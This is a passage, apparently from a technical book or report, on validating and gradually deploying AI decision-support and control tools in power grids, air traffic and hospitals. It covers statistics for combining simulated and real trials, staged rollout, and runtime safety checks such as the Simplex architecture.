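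The weights correct for the difference between $Q$ and $P$, which the testers know because they chose $Q$. But $P$ is the simulator's model of normal operation, and the simulator also determines which runs fail. If the real neighbour acts at the same moment in one case in 100 rather than the simulated one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and the calculation won't show the error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeating runs reduces sampling uncertainty but leaves systematic modelling errors in place.

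Autonomous-vehicle researchers can check simulated traffic against real statistics because crash records are plentiful. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake so that the simulated mix of crash types matches the recorded one. A control room, by contrast, may have only a handful of recorded cases in which both sides of a border acted at once.

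### Requiring less of the AI

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

A separate checker that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous proposals would reduce the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 600. The assistant would then only need to keep dangerous proposals below one in 100, which the company can show in a month if 299 out of 299 proposals are harmless. The company also has to test the checker, which it can do by planting 299 dangerous proposals. If the checker blocks them all, that would support the 99 per cent figure.

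This multiplication is valid only if the checker catches the assistant's own mistakes as reliably as it catches planted ones. A checker that, like the assistant, treats the neighbouring grid as a fixed load would approve the same bad substation splits.

### Combining simulated and real runs

The company will have many simulated runs and a few real ones, and it can use both. For some real trials, it runs the same case in the simulator. Let $y_i$ be the real outcome of pair $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, with 1 for a bad result and 0 for a good one, and let $f'_j$ be the outcomes of $N$ further simulated runs. The estimate is

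$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average error of the simulator over the pairs. If the scenarios are independent draws from the same mix, the simulator's bias cancels out on average. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

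More simulation shrinks the first part of the variance almost to zero but doesn't change the second. With real trials alone, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$, so even unlimited simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do.

Suppose the company wants to know how often a line is still overloaded ten minutes after an accepted proposal. In 100,000 simulated runs this happens 10 per cent of the time. The company also has 200 pairs:

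| | Real line relieved | Real line still overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated line relieved | 176 | 8 |
| Simulated line still overloaded | 2 | 14 |

The real rate in these pairs is 22 out of 200, or 11 per cent, and the simulated rate is 8 per cent. The simulator was therefore too optimistic by 3 percentage points, and the combined estimate is 10 + 3 = 13 per cent. This is higher than the 11 per cent from real trials alone because these 200 cases were slightly easier than average, as we can see from the simulator's lower rate for them. The variance of the differences is 10/200 − 0.03² ≈ 0.049, compared with 0.098 for the real outcomes, so the pairs are worth about 400 unpaired real trials and the margin of error falls from 4.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

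*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested SureSim, which uses this kind of estimate, on robot arms that pick up objects. The tests used 60 pairs and hundreds of extra simulations. When simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 per cent. When the correlation was about zero, it did not reduce the number.

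A related method multiplies the simulated results by a factor that reflects how well they predict the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with $k$ extra simulations and a correlation of $\rho$, the best factor gives a variance of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

For a car's closest distance to other vehicles at junctions, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real trials. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07 and the gain was negligible.

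These successes involve averages of common events. Luo and colleagues state that their method does not cover rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose the company's 200 pairs contain no failures, real or simulated, while the simulator's overall failure rate is one in 20,000. Every difference is zero, so the estimate stays at one in 20,000, and the variance formula, with its values estimated from the data, gives a tiny margin of error. But by the rule of three, 200 pairs without a false clearance are compatible with a false clearance rate as high as 1.5 per cent. That limit is 300 times the estimate, and no better than the company could have claimed from its 200 real trials alone. Badithela and colleagues avoid the false precision by using intervals that remain valid for small samples, but those intervals will be wide.

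Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use a method that does not need pairs. For each possible failure rate $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with wealth of 1 and bets against that rate before every real trial. The simulators help to choose the bet $\lambda$, and the real outcome $y$ then multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1 + \lambda(y-\mu)$. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the wealth has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so testers rule out any rate for which it does. The result is valid even with a bad simulator, and testers may stop at any time. In their experiments, the intervals were about 52 per cent narrower than those of other methods, or 32 per cent with 30 or fewer real trials.

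When there are no failures, even this method needs at least as many trials as the rule of three. The largest bet it allows multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most $1/(1-\mu)$ after each harmless proposal. For the wealth to reach 20, the gambler needs $(1-\mu)^n \le 0.05$, which is the condition this section started with. However good the simulators are, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless proposals.

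The company can do better by choosing which real trials to run. If physics and past recordings give good reason to trust the simulator for everything except the 5 per cent of proposals that push power across the border, only those need new evidence. A false clearance rate of one in 500 among them would add one in 10,000 to the overall rate, and ruling out anything higher takes about 1,500 cases. Only 180 such cases arise each year, so waiting for them would again take eight years. But the company could replay ten border cases a day to the neighbour's real operators on a simulated grid and finish in 150 working days. The operators would know that it was an exercise, but their reactions would not be simulated.

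## From shadow running to limited authority in live operation

Joint exercises with the neighbouring control room still don't show how the switching assistant performs on the real grid. The company can introduce it there in five steps, each of which gives it more influence over what happens:

1. **Replay.** The company feeds the assistant recorded data from past days and looks at what it would have proposed.
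2. **Shadow running.** The assistant receives live data, and the company records its decisions without acting on them.
3. **Advisory use.** The assistant makes proposals in the live control room, and an operator decides.
4. **Limited authority.** The assistant acts by itself within narrow limits, while an operator or a simpler system stands ready to take over.
5. **Wider authority.** The company extends the limits to more kinds of action, more places or more hours.

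| Step | New evidence | What it cannot show | Move up when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | How the AI copes with real, faulty data | What a different action would have led to | It handles recordings that its developers have never seen | It fails on newer recordings |
| Shadow running | Whether it keeps up with today's grid | Consequences of its proposals, and people's reactions to them | Proposals arrive in time and reviewers find no dangerous ones | Reviewers find a dangerous proposal |
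| Advisory use | Outcomes of accepted proposals, and how operators use them | Outcomes of refused proposals | Results beat those of unaided operators, and refusals are rare | Operators approve without checking, or neighbours report surprises |
| Limited authority | Outcomes of the AI's own actions, and whether takeovers work | Anything outside the limits | Results hold over a number of actions fixed in advance | A takeover fails, or the AI exceeds a limit |
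| Wider authority | Combined effects of many sites, hours and users | Rare events that have not happened yet | Each extension has evidence of its own | Problems appear that the narrower limits had prevented |

### Replay and the sepsis alert

Recorded data contain problems that most simulators leave out, such as frozen sensors and late messages. Replaying the data tests whether the assistant can cope with them, and the company may be able to run a whole year overnight. But, as with BluebirdDT's replays of air traffic, the recordings show only what followed from the decisions people made. Testers should therefore return the assistant to the recorded state before each decision and judge each one separately.

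Recordings also reflect what people already knew, which can make a tool look better than it is. This seems to have happened with the sepsis alert from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the alert with little independent evidence of its accuracy. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alert on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it would have raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

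Epic objected that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the alert. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason for the difference in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The alert did well when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Its AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance level when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Much of the alert's apparent accuracy came from data that doctors produced because they already suspected an infection.

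The same thing could happen on a grid. If the recordings include the operators' calls to power stations, an assistant could learn to detect overloads from those calls. Its detections could be very reliable, but they would come a few minutes after the operator had noticed the overload.

### What shadow running leaves unobserved

Using live data avoids part of this problem, because the assistant has to commit to a proposal before anyone knows what will happen. Shadow running also shows whether proposals arrive in time and whether there are too many. It puts no customers at risk if the operators on shift don't see the proposals.

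The main limit of shadow running is that nobody carries out the AI's action, so its consequences never occur and neighbours, customers and field crews have nothing to react to. Only the outcomes of the operator's own action can be observed, and these can be used to evaluate the AI only when it would have taken the same action.

Suppose the switching assistant makes 1,825 consequential proposals in six months of shadow running. In 1,425 cases the operator independently takes the same action, and in 57 of these the line is still overloaded ten minutes later. In the other 400 cases the operator does something else. The assistant's failure rate would be 3 per cent (57 out of 1,825) if all 400 of those proposals would have worked, and 25 per cent (457 out of 1,825) if none would have.

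The gap between these two figures equals the share of cases in which the assistant and the operator disagree, so a longer shadow run doesn't narrow it. If they always agreed, the gap would disappear, but the assistant would be useful only for its speed. The assistant can improve on the operator's decisions only where the two disagree, and in those cases shadow running doesn't show the outcome of the assistant's choice.

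There are two partial remedies. Experienced operators can review the disagreements without knowing which action came from the assistant, which yields informed opinions and will probably expose the worst proposals. The company can also simulate the assistant's alternative from the recorded state of the grid. This relies on the simulator again, but the company can check part of it during shadow running by comparing the simulated effect of each operator's action with the measured one. If the two match for hundreds of switching actions, the simulator probably models the physics of the lines correctly. However, the neighbour's reactions in those data are to the operator's actions, not the assistant's.

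Once proposals arrive reliably and reviewers have gone through a few hundred disagreements, further months of shadow running add little beyond coverage of another season or a new grid configuration.

### Real hardware and a simulated grid

Another way around the limit is to let the AI act on real equipment while the rest of the system is simulated. National Grid, which owns the electricity transmission network in England and Wales, did this with several partners at a London data centre. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports that Emerald AI's software controlled a cluster of 96 graphics processors over several days. The testers sent the software more than 200 simulated grid events, and it reduced the cluster's electricity use in response.

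The software cut demand by up to 40 per cent without interrupting key computing tasks, and in one scenario by about 30 per cent within 30 seconds. Both results come from physical machines, so they include delays that a simulator might miss, like the slow dimming of the household lamps. But 40 per cent is a maximum, and a grid operator relying on the software would want to know the smallest reduction and how often it fell short of what the event required.

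The trial shows that the equipment can respond, but not how a real grid would react. A cluster of 96 processors is a tiny load, and a real grid event would involve many data centres at once. If they all reduced demand within 30 seconds and then returned to full power together, the rise in demand could itself cause a problem. The sensible next step would be for the grid operator to send a real signal to one data centre when the grid doesn't depend on the response.

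### GridOptions at TenneT

Advisory use is the first step at which the AI can change what happens in the real system, so it can reveal benefits that accuracy figures miss. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's sepsis alert in a Cleveland emergency department by randomizing whether staff and a pharmacist received the warning. Among the 598 patients, those in the warning group typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A mediocre predictor can apparently help if someone acts on it, although the trial doesn't separate the alert's effect from the pharmacist's.

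The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses GridOptions in this advisory way. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flows. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecasts lead to overloads. GridOptions shows them different strategies, each a schedule of which substations to split or rejoin and when. For each strategy, they can see how much switching it requires and the highest line loadings hour by hour, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any one element. The default strategy leaves every substation whole, and operators prefer it if it works.

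The full search is an optimisation without machine learning. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for all permitted configurations, discards most of them, and keeps 20 to 30 schedules that differ from each other. The simulator that operators already use every day then recalculates these more precisely. This takes a lot of computing time, and new schedules every evening would also overload the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar schedule thoroughly before they can apply it.

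TenneT therefore put a smaller version into the control room. The search runs separately on a large set of past days, and the developers review promising strategies with the operators. Those that pass join a fixed shortlist, which TenneT might update once a month. Each evening, the tool only calculates how the shortlisted strategies would perform the next day. This combines replay with advisory use well, because operators never have to judge a strategy for the first time under pressure. However, the shortlist may not include the best strategy for an unusual day.

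Viebahn and colleagues report that, in load-flow calculations, fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. Because day-ahead forecasts are usually flawed, they suggest a future extension that would check the strategies afterwards against real-time data. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but give no figures for it.

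*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of all eight of the tool's users at the time, who were senior operators. Each had a session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed all the tasks without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Three operators, two of them chosen because they had done so well, then worked on larger tasks and rated workload and usability.

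| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

The test included the whole user group, so there is no doubt about whether the participants resemble the users. But a workload of zero probably reflects a calm session more than the tool, and two of the three people it came from were among the best at using the tool. As Viebahn and colleagues point out, the test contained no cases in which the tool offered a poor solution. It therefore shows that the operators can use GridOptions, but not that they can tell when to ignore it. It also did not measure whether the grid had fewer overloads.

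TenneT has also looked at using such a tool closer to real time. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) outlines how an operator facing a sudden outage could restrict the search to one region and get results in under five minutes. The tool would still only advise, but this use should count as a new step with its own shadow run, because an operator with a line about to trip may have to accept the result without the time a day-ahead planner has to examine it and consult colleagues.

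GridOptions's progress is fairly typical of such tools. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review of this kind of software by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), found partly developed tools in operation at 13 grid operators, but says that current ones remain confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

### SMART in American airspace

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved much faster with SMART, a platform that predicts airspace congestion and suggests better routes and departure times. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an FAA adviser described the plan as a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. The FAA started using SMART on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington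 airspace*, the aim was to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, explains that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the platform's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to the local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and the software is not connected to the systems they use to do this.

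The FAA had planned 90 days of validation. On day 50 (10 November), it extended SMART to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports. It said the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each.

That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. Unlike the number of flights, the saving has to be estimated, because it is the difference between the route flown and one that nobody flew. It also covers only the suggestions that people accepted. Judging the tool would require knowing how many suggestions staff refused and why, and whether the reroutes delayed any other flights.

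On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he attributed the expansion to industry requests to try the tool on other routes. When a member of Congress asked what benchmarks would show whether SMART was ready to expand, he mentioned an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmarks.

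Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights to divert. He said SMART could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this claim by replaying the data available that morning, as long as it also replayed days when a forecast storm never arrived.

SMART's separation from controllers' systems limits the harm a bad suggestion can do. When a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide three days after the expansion, the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because of this separation, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. The expansion was therefore probably less dangerous than its critics feared. The decision to expand was still poor, because without a stated benchmark nobody can tell whether day 50 was too early or what result would make the FAA limit SMART to Washington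 again.

### From advice to automatic action at Swissgrid

Good results in advisory use don't show that the AI can act alone, because operators have already removed the proposals they distrusted. Suppose they accept 900 of the switching assistant's 1,000 proposals, and nine of those 900, or 1 per cent, turn out badly. If half of the 100 refused proposals would also have turned out badly, the assistant acting alone would have had 59 bad outcomes in 1,000, or almost 6 per cent. The company should therefore examine the refusals before it grants any authority, and grant it first for types of action that operators almost never refuse.

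Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission grid operator, has taken this step with its Optimizer. When generation and consumption deviate from the schedule, Swissgrid has to call up control energy, which is extra or reduced generation at short notice, to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. The Optimizer predicts how much control energy Swissgrid will need and selects the cheapest offers.

Swissgrid's tool began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used. According to Swissgrid, they were sceptical and using it took too much time, so the company brought in interns to help in the control room and increase its use. The project team then turned the tool into an "autopilot" that activates control energy automatically, and brought it into regular operation between January and May 2025. Operators now check and categorise its results regularly.

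This oversight differs from approval because the activation has already happened by the time an operator looks at the result. It may still be reasonable for this task, since the decisions come too often and too fast for careful approval, and choosing an expensive offer wastes money without endangering anyone. Activating far too much or too little would be more serious, but operators can correct it if they notice quickly, whereas they have no such chance when a substation split trips a second line.

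The order of events at Swissgrid is less reassuring. Advisory use produces little evidence about a tool if operators hardly use it, and a higher usage rate shows that people follow the advice more often, not that the advice is good. Swissgrid may well have compared the Optimizer's choices with its operators' choices before automating the process, but its account describes a decision to "simply give it a try".

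In its annual report, Swissgrid says that the autopilot has already saved tens of millions of francs. The saving is plausible, but other things changed in the same period. Besides the AI tool, slides by the Swiss energy company Primeo Energie (2026) list a price cap of €1,000 from March 2025, and better solar forecasts and additional flexible capacity that year. A new pricing mechanism meant to reduce the use of control energy followed in January 2026 (Swissgrid, 2026). A simple comparison of costs before and after would attribute the effects of all these changes to the autopilot. Swissgrid could get a much better estimate by calculating what its operators' usual rules would have selected from the same offers in the same quarter-hours.

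### A field trial designed to measure an effect

Operation Blue Skies will attempt that kind of measurement on real flights. Aircraft flying through cold, humid air can leave long-lasting condensation trails that trap heat, and a small change of altitude can prevent them. Google's AI will forecast where such trails will form, and air traffic controllers at NATS will ask some flights over the eastern North Atlantic to climb or descend. The trial is due to run in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, with about 20 to 40 test days in each, according to *Operation Blue Skies*, the announcement by the research organisation Contrails.org.

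The partners reached this point in stages. Research led by Imperial College London in 2020 suggested that changing the altitude of under 2 per cent of flights could cut warming from contrails by 59 per cent. Imperial College London's *World’s first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation’s climate* cites this result as the basis for the trial. Researchers then simulated contrail avoidance in airlines' planning software and tested it on individual flights. The UK Jet Zero Taskforce's *Contrail Impact Mitigation Task and Finish Group Report* concluded that models alone were not enough and recommended physical trials of increasing complexity.

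Single flights could not show what happens when controllers move many aircraft in the same airspace. An aircraft that climbs to avoid humid air may occupy a level that another aircraft needs. Only a trial with an air traffic service can show how often this happens and how much work it causes.

To limit the risk, the tests will change altitudes by at most 2,000 feet, in quieter periods and through the usual communication channels. NATS will also do a safety assessment and train its controllers. Of the roughly 10,000 flights that will pass through during the tests, a few hundred will change altitude, according to Los Angeles Times' *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026). A NATS manager says in Watson's *Mit KI gegen Erderwärmung* that a manoeuvre does not take place if there is the slightest operational concern.

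Google will check the results on satellite images, while Imperial and the University of Cambridge independently verify the effect on the climate. Google's technical lead expects moving 1 to 5 per cent of the flights to be enough for a statistically significant reduction. If the organisers choose the days with the most trails in the forecast, ordinary days will be a poor comparison. It would be better to pick pairs of days with similar forecasts and toss a coin to decide which day in each pair the controllers intervene on.

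The switching assistant's company could adopt this design for advisory use. Among days with similar forecasts, it would choose at random on which days the operators see the assistant's proposals, and current sensors in the neighbour's substation would provide the independent measurement.

### Deciding when to move up or step back

A blackout is a useless trigger for stepping back, because it comes too late and, with luck, never. The company needs events that happen often enough to count, for example lines that are still above 100 per cent ten minutes after an accepted proposal, or calls from the neighbour asking what just happened. Its written rules might look like this (the numbers are invented):

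- **From shadow running to advisory use.** At least 99 per cent of proposals arrive with three minutes or more to spare, and a blind review of 300 disagreements finds no dangerous proposal.
- **From advisory use to limited authority.** The assistant may carry out one type of action, in substations far from the border, if operators have accepted the last 300 proposals of that type and none led to an overload. By the rule of three, this rules out a failure rate above 1 per cent for that type.
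- **From limited to wider authority.** One new substation or type of action at a time, each after its own period of advisory use.
- **Back one step, immediately.** Any dangerous action, any failed takeover, or two unexplained calls from the neighbour in a month.
- **Back to shadow running.** Any significant update to the assistant or the grid.

A limit of 1 per cent would be far too weak for dangerous actions in general. It is tolerable here only because the actions are minor, the lines are far from the border and an operator is ready to reverse them. Each further extension of the system's authority removes part of that protection, so it needs more evidence than the one before.

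The fallback also needs testing during limited authority. If an operator has never had to take over, the company has no evidence that takeovers work, however well the assistant has performed. The company can switch the assistant off without warning on a quiet afternoon and measure how long the operator takes to notice.

Confirmation bias is as much a danger here as in an assurance case, so someone outside the project should decide whether to give the assistant more authority at each stage, using criteria written down beforehand. Returning it to advisory use should also be easy. If the company has reduced its night shift because the assistant works so well, it will have to find operators first, and it probably won't follow the rule for going back.

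### Exposure of the public and the cost of waiting

Critics of staged trials object that every step after shadow running exposes people to risk without their consent. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. The staff who had to work with the system, SMART, were also poorly prepared. In a letter described in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, members of Congress said that frontline staff had learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all.

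Staged trials can look far too slow. NATS has worked on condensation trails since 2020 and will not finish the second winter of trials until 2028. On the grid, NESO estimates that software able to consider two or three switching actions together could save a further 1 to 3 per cent of Britain's balancing costs. It puts the saving at up to £75 million a year, which implies about £25 million at the low end. Waiting would delay such savings, and it can also make operations less safe if the tool is better than the people it assists.

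The harm from delay and the harm from premature use can both be estimated for the switching assistant. In the earlier example, operators make 7.3 dangerous decisions a year. An assistant twice as safe would make 3.65, so each year of delay results in 3.65 dangerous decisions that it would have avoided. But if the assistant turns out to be half as safe as the operators, putting it in charge at once adds 7.3 a year. Immediate full use leads to fewer dangerous decisions on average only if the company is more than two-thirds sure that it has the safer assistant, and simulator results alone hardly justify that confidence.

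However, six months of shadow running delays the whole benefit, which means about 1.8 more dangerous decisions if the assistant is good, and it does not show how the neighbour reacts. In advisory use, operators can benefit from good proposals straight away and refuse bad ones. This favours keeping shadow running short and spending longer on advisory use, with a comparison group and published criteria. It does not justify skipping a step or giving the assistant authority near the border before anyone has seen how the neighbour reacts.

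Nobody can ask every passenger or every household on the grid for consent, so the public needs some other protection. NATS has told people what the trial involves and when controllers will not intervene, and universities will check the outcome. A grid company could similarly publish its criteria before the trial and every step back afterwards. It could also agree the border cases with the neighbouring company, whose customers would share the risk but get little of the benefit.

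## Limits, monitoring and human takeover during operation

A company that has taken its assistant from replay to limited authority has evidence only about the conditions the assistant encountered during those stages. The next winter may be colder, or a neighbouring operator may rebuild a substation. Even if nothing changes, live testing can't rule out rare failures within a reasonable time. Limits that block bad proposals during operation reduce how much the company has to know beforehand, because it doesn't need to have seen every kind of bad proposal.

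### The operating envelope

Like a simulator, a live system can have an operating envelope, the declared conditions within which claims about it are meant to hold. For the switching assistant, these might be:

- The region has at most two planned outages.
- At least 95 per cent of line measurements arrive, none of them more than a minute old.
- Voltages on the 400-kilovolt lines stay between 380 and 420 kilovolts.
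- The data link to the neighbouring control room works, and that control room has no AI assistant of its own.
- Two operators are on shift, and both have practised without the assistant in the past three months.

A computer or a shift manager can check each of these conditions, but not one such as "normal operation". The conditions about people belong on the list because the evidence from advisory use came from a particular crew and a particular neighbour.

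A narrow envelope is easier to defend, but the assistant spends more time outside it. If each of the five conditions held 98 per cent of the time and they failed independently, all five would hold only about 90 per cent of the time. In practice, they would tend to fail together on stormy days, when operators most want help.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance means that a simpler, trusted mechanism checks an AI's actions during operation and takes over when a limit is reached. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify fully, with a simple one that performs worse but that engineers can analyse. It works like this:

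1. The AI proposes an action.
2. A checker calculates every state that the action could lead to before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller acts instead.
5. The AI gets control back once the system is comfortably inside the safe region again.

The third step is stricter than asking whether the next state is safe. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, ten metres from a wall, is undamaged, but no brakes can save it. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and $F(x,a)$ the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $x$. The checker allows the action only if

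$$F(x,a) \subseteq R.$$

A system that starts in $R$ then stays safe whatever the AI proposes, because every permitted action ends in $R$, and the simple controller can take over from there. This argument assumes nothing about the AI, so it still holds after the AI is updated. But it assumes that $F$ contains what will actually happen, that the simple controller works as analysed, and that the checker finishes in time.

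### A power-flow check for each proposal

For the switching assistant, the simple controller could be the operators' previous procedure of asking a power station to reduce its output. This costs more than switching, but everyone understands it. When the power station's response time leaves the operator five minutes to decide, a substation split is recoverable only if the operator can tell within that time whether it has worked.

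The checker also calculates the line loadings after the split, and again for the loss of each remaining element. With 200 elements, this takes 201 power-flow calculations, or about two seconds at a hundredth of a second each. The checker rejects any proposal that leaves a line above its limit.

Now suppose the neighbour opened a line three minutes ago and the checker's network model still shows it as closed. The checker calculates that the overloaded line will drop to 91 per cent and approves the split, but the real loading is 108 per cent. The error comes from the outdated network model, so proving the checker's code correct would not prevent it.

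The company can make $F$ larger. If the neighbour might open any one of six lines near the border, the checker can repeat its work for each, which takes 1,407 calculations and about 14 seconds. It then rejects the split, because in one of the seven versions the line reaches 108 per cent. But it also rejects many harmless proposals, perhaps 60 of the 180 a year that push power across the border. The company could therefore respond to a rejection by phoning the neighbour instead of refusing the proposal. Even the wider check covers only the errors that someone listed. If the model contains the wrong limit for a line, or the danger is something other than an overload, the proposal still gets through.

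### Detecting a departure from the envelope

A broken data link is easy to notice, but other problems show up only as predictions that gradually get worse. One way to measure this decline is conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to calculate a range for its next prediction.

Suppose the company has recorded 199 switching actions, with the predicted and measured line loading for each. It sorts the errors by size and finds that the 190th smallest is 4 percentage points. For the next action, it reports the prediction plus or minus 4 points. If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 190 in 200 chance, or 95 per cent, of being among the smallest 190. With $n$ recorded cases and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the error to use is number

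$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the sorted list.

This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide. It does require new cases to come from the same mix as the old ones, and they may no longer do so when conditions change. The method can't guarantee accuracy outside the envelope, but it can be used to detect a change. About five of the next 100 measurements should fall outside their ranges, so 15 would be strong evidence that conditions have changed.

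The 95 per cent is also an average over all cases. Border cases make up 5 per cent of proposals, so the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everything else, and the overall figure would still be 95 per cent. The company should therefore calibrate the border cases separately.

Another approach is to run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. This often works when the models were trained on different data, because their outputs tend to diverge on unfamiliar inputs. But it has no general guarantee, and it fails when the models share a mistake, just as two simulators can agree and both be wrong.

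A warning also has to lead to a response. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a framework by Marot and colleagues in which a grid agent alerts operators in advance when confidence in its actions is low, so that they aren't drawn in at the last moment. Switching the AI off is not always the right response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example that stopping a robot immediately can be dangerous when it is carrying a load. An advisory assistant can usually just stop giving advice, but one with authority to act may have completed only the first of two switching steps, and stopping there could be worse than completing the second or reversing the first. The company has to define in advance how to end every sequence safely.

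### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The official investigation does not list AI among the causes, but the blackout shows how a grid can leave the conditions its planners assumed while the usual checks still look fine. It was Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

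Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Generators can absorb it to lower the voltage or supply it to raise the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, show how this caused trouble. For a plant with a typical setting (a power factor of 0.98), the reactive power absorbed is

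$$Q = \tan(\arccos 0.98)\,P \approx 0.203\,P,$$

where $P$ is the plant's output. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, so they absorbed roughly 100 megavars less, and the voltage rose.

At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Losing that absorption pushed the voltage up further, which disconnected more plants, and 27 seconds later the system had collapsed. In the half hour before, operators had damped two oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which unintentionally raised the voltage. An assistant that relieves overloads could also raise the voltage this way while its checker, which tests only line loadings, approves every step.

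Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that all the operators' coordination calculations that morning showed the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any one element. Albustami and Taha explain why such a check can miss this kind of collapse. The check calculates what flows and transmission voltages will be once the grid has settled, but protection relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, and may act before the grid settles.

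The table compares common planning assumptions with the day itself and with the Grid2Op competition, in which researchers train and test AI for grids.

| Planning assumption | On 28 April | In the Grid2Op competition |
|---|---|---|
| Failures come one at a time | Linked trips removed over 2.5 gigawatts of generation | An opponent disconnects lines, but no generator trips because of high voltage |
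| Generators control voltage as the rules require | Several large ones fell short | The power-flow calculation has generators hold their set voltage |
| Plants stay connected while voltage is within limits | At least ten trips broke the applicable requirements | No overvoltage relays |
| Operators have minutes to respond | 27 seconds passed between the first large trip and the collapse | Decisions every five minutes |
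| Operators can see what is generating | Small solar installations dropped out unseen | The agent sees the whole network |

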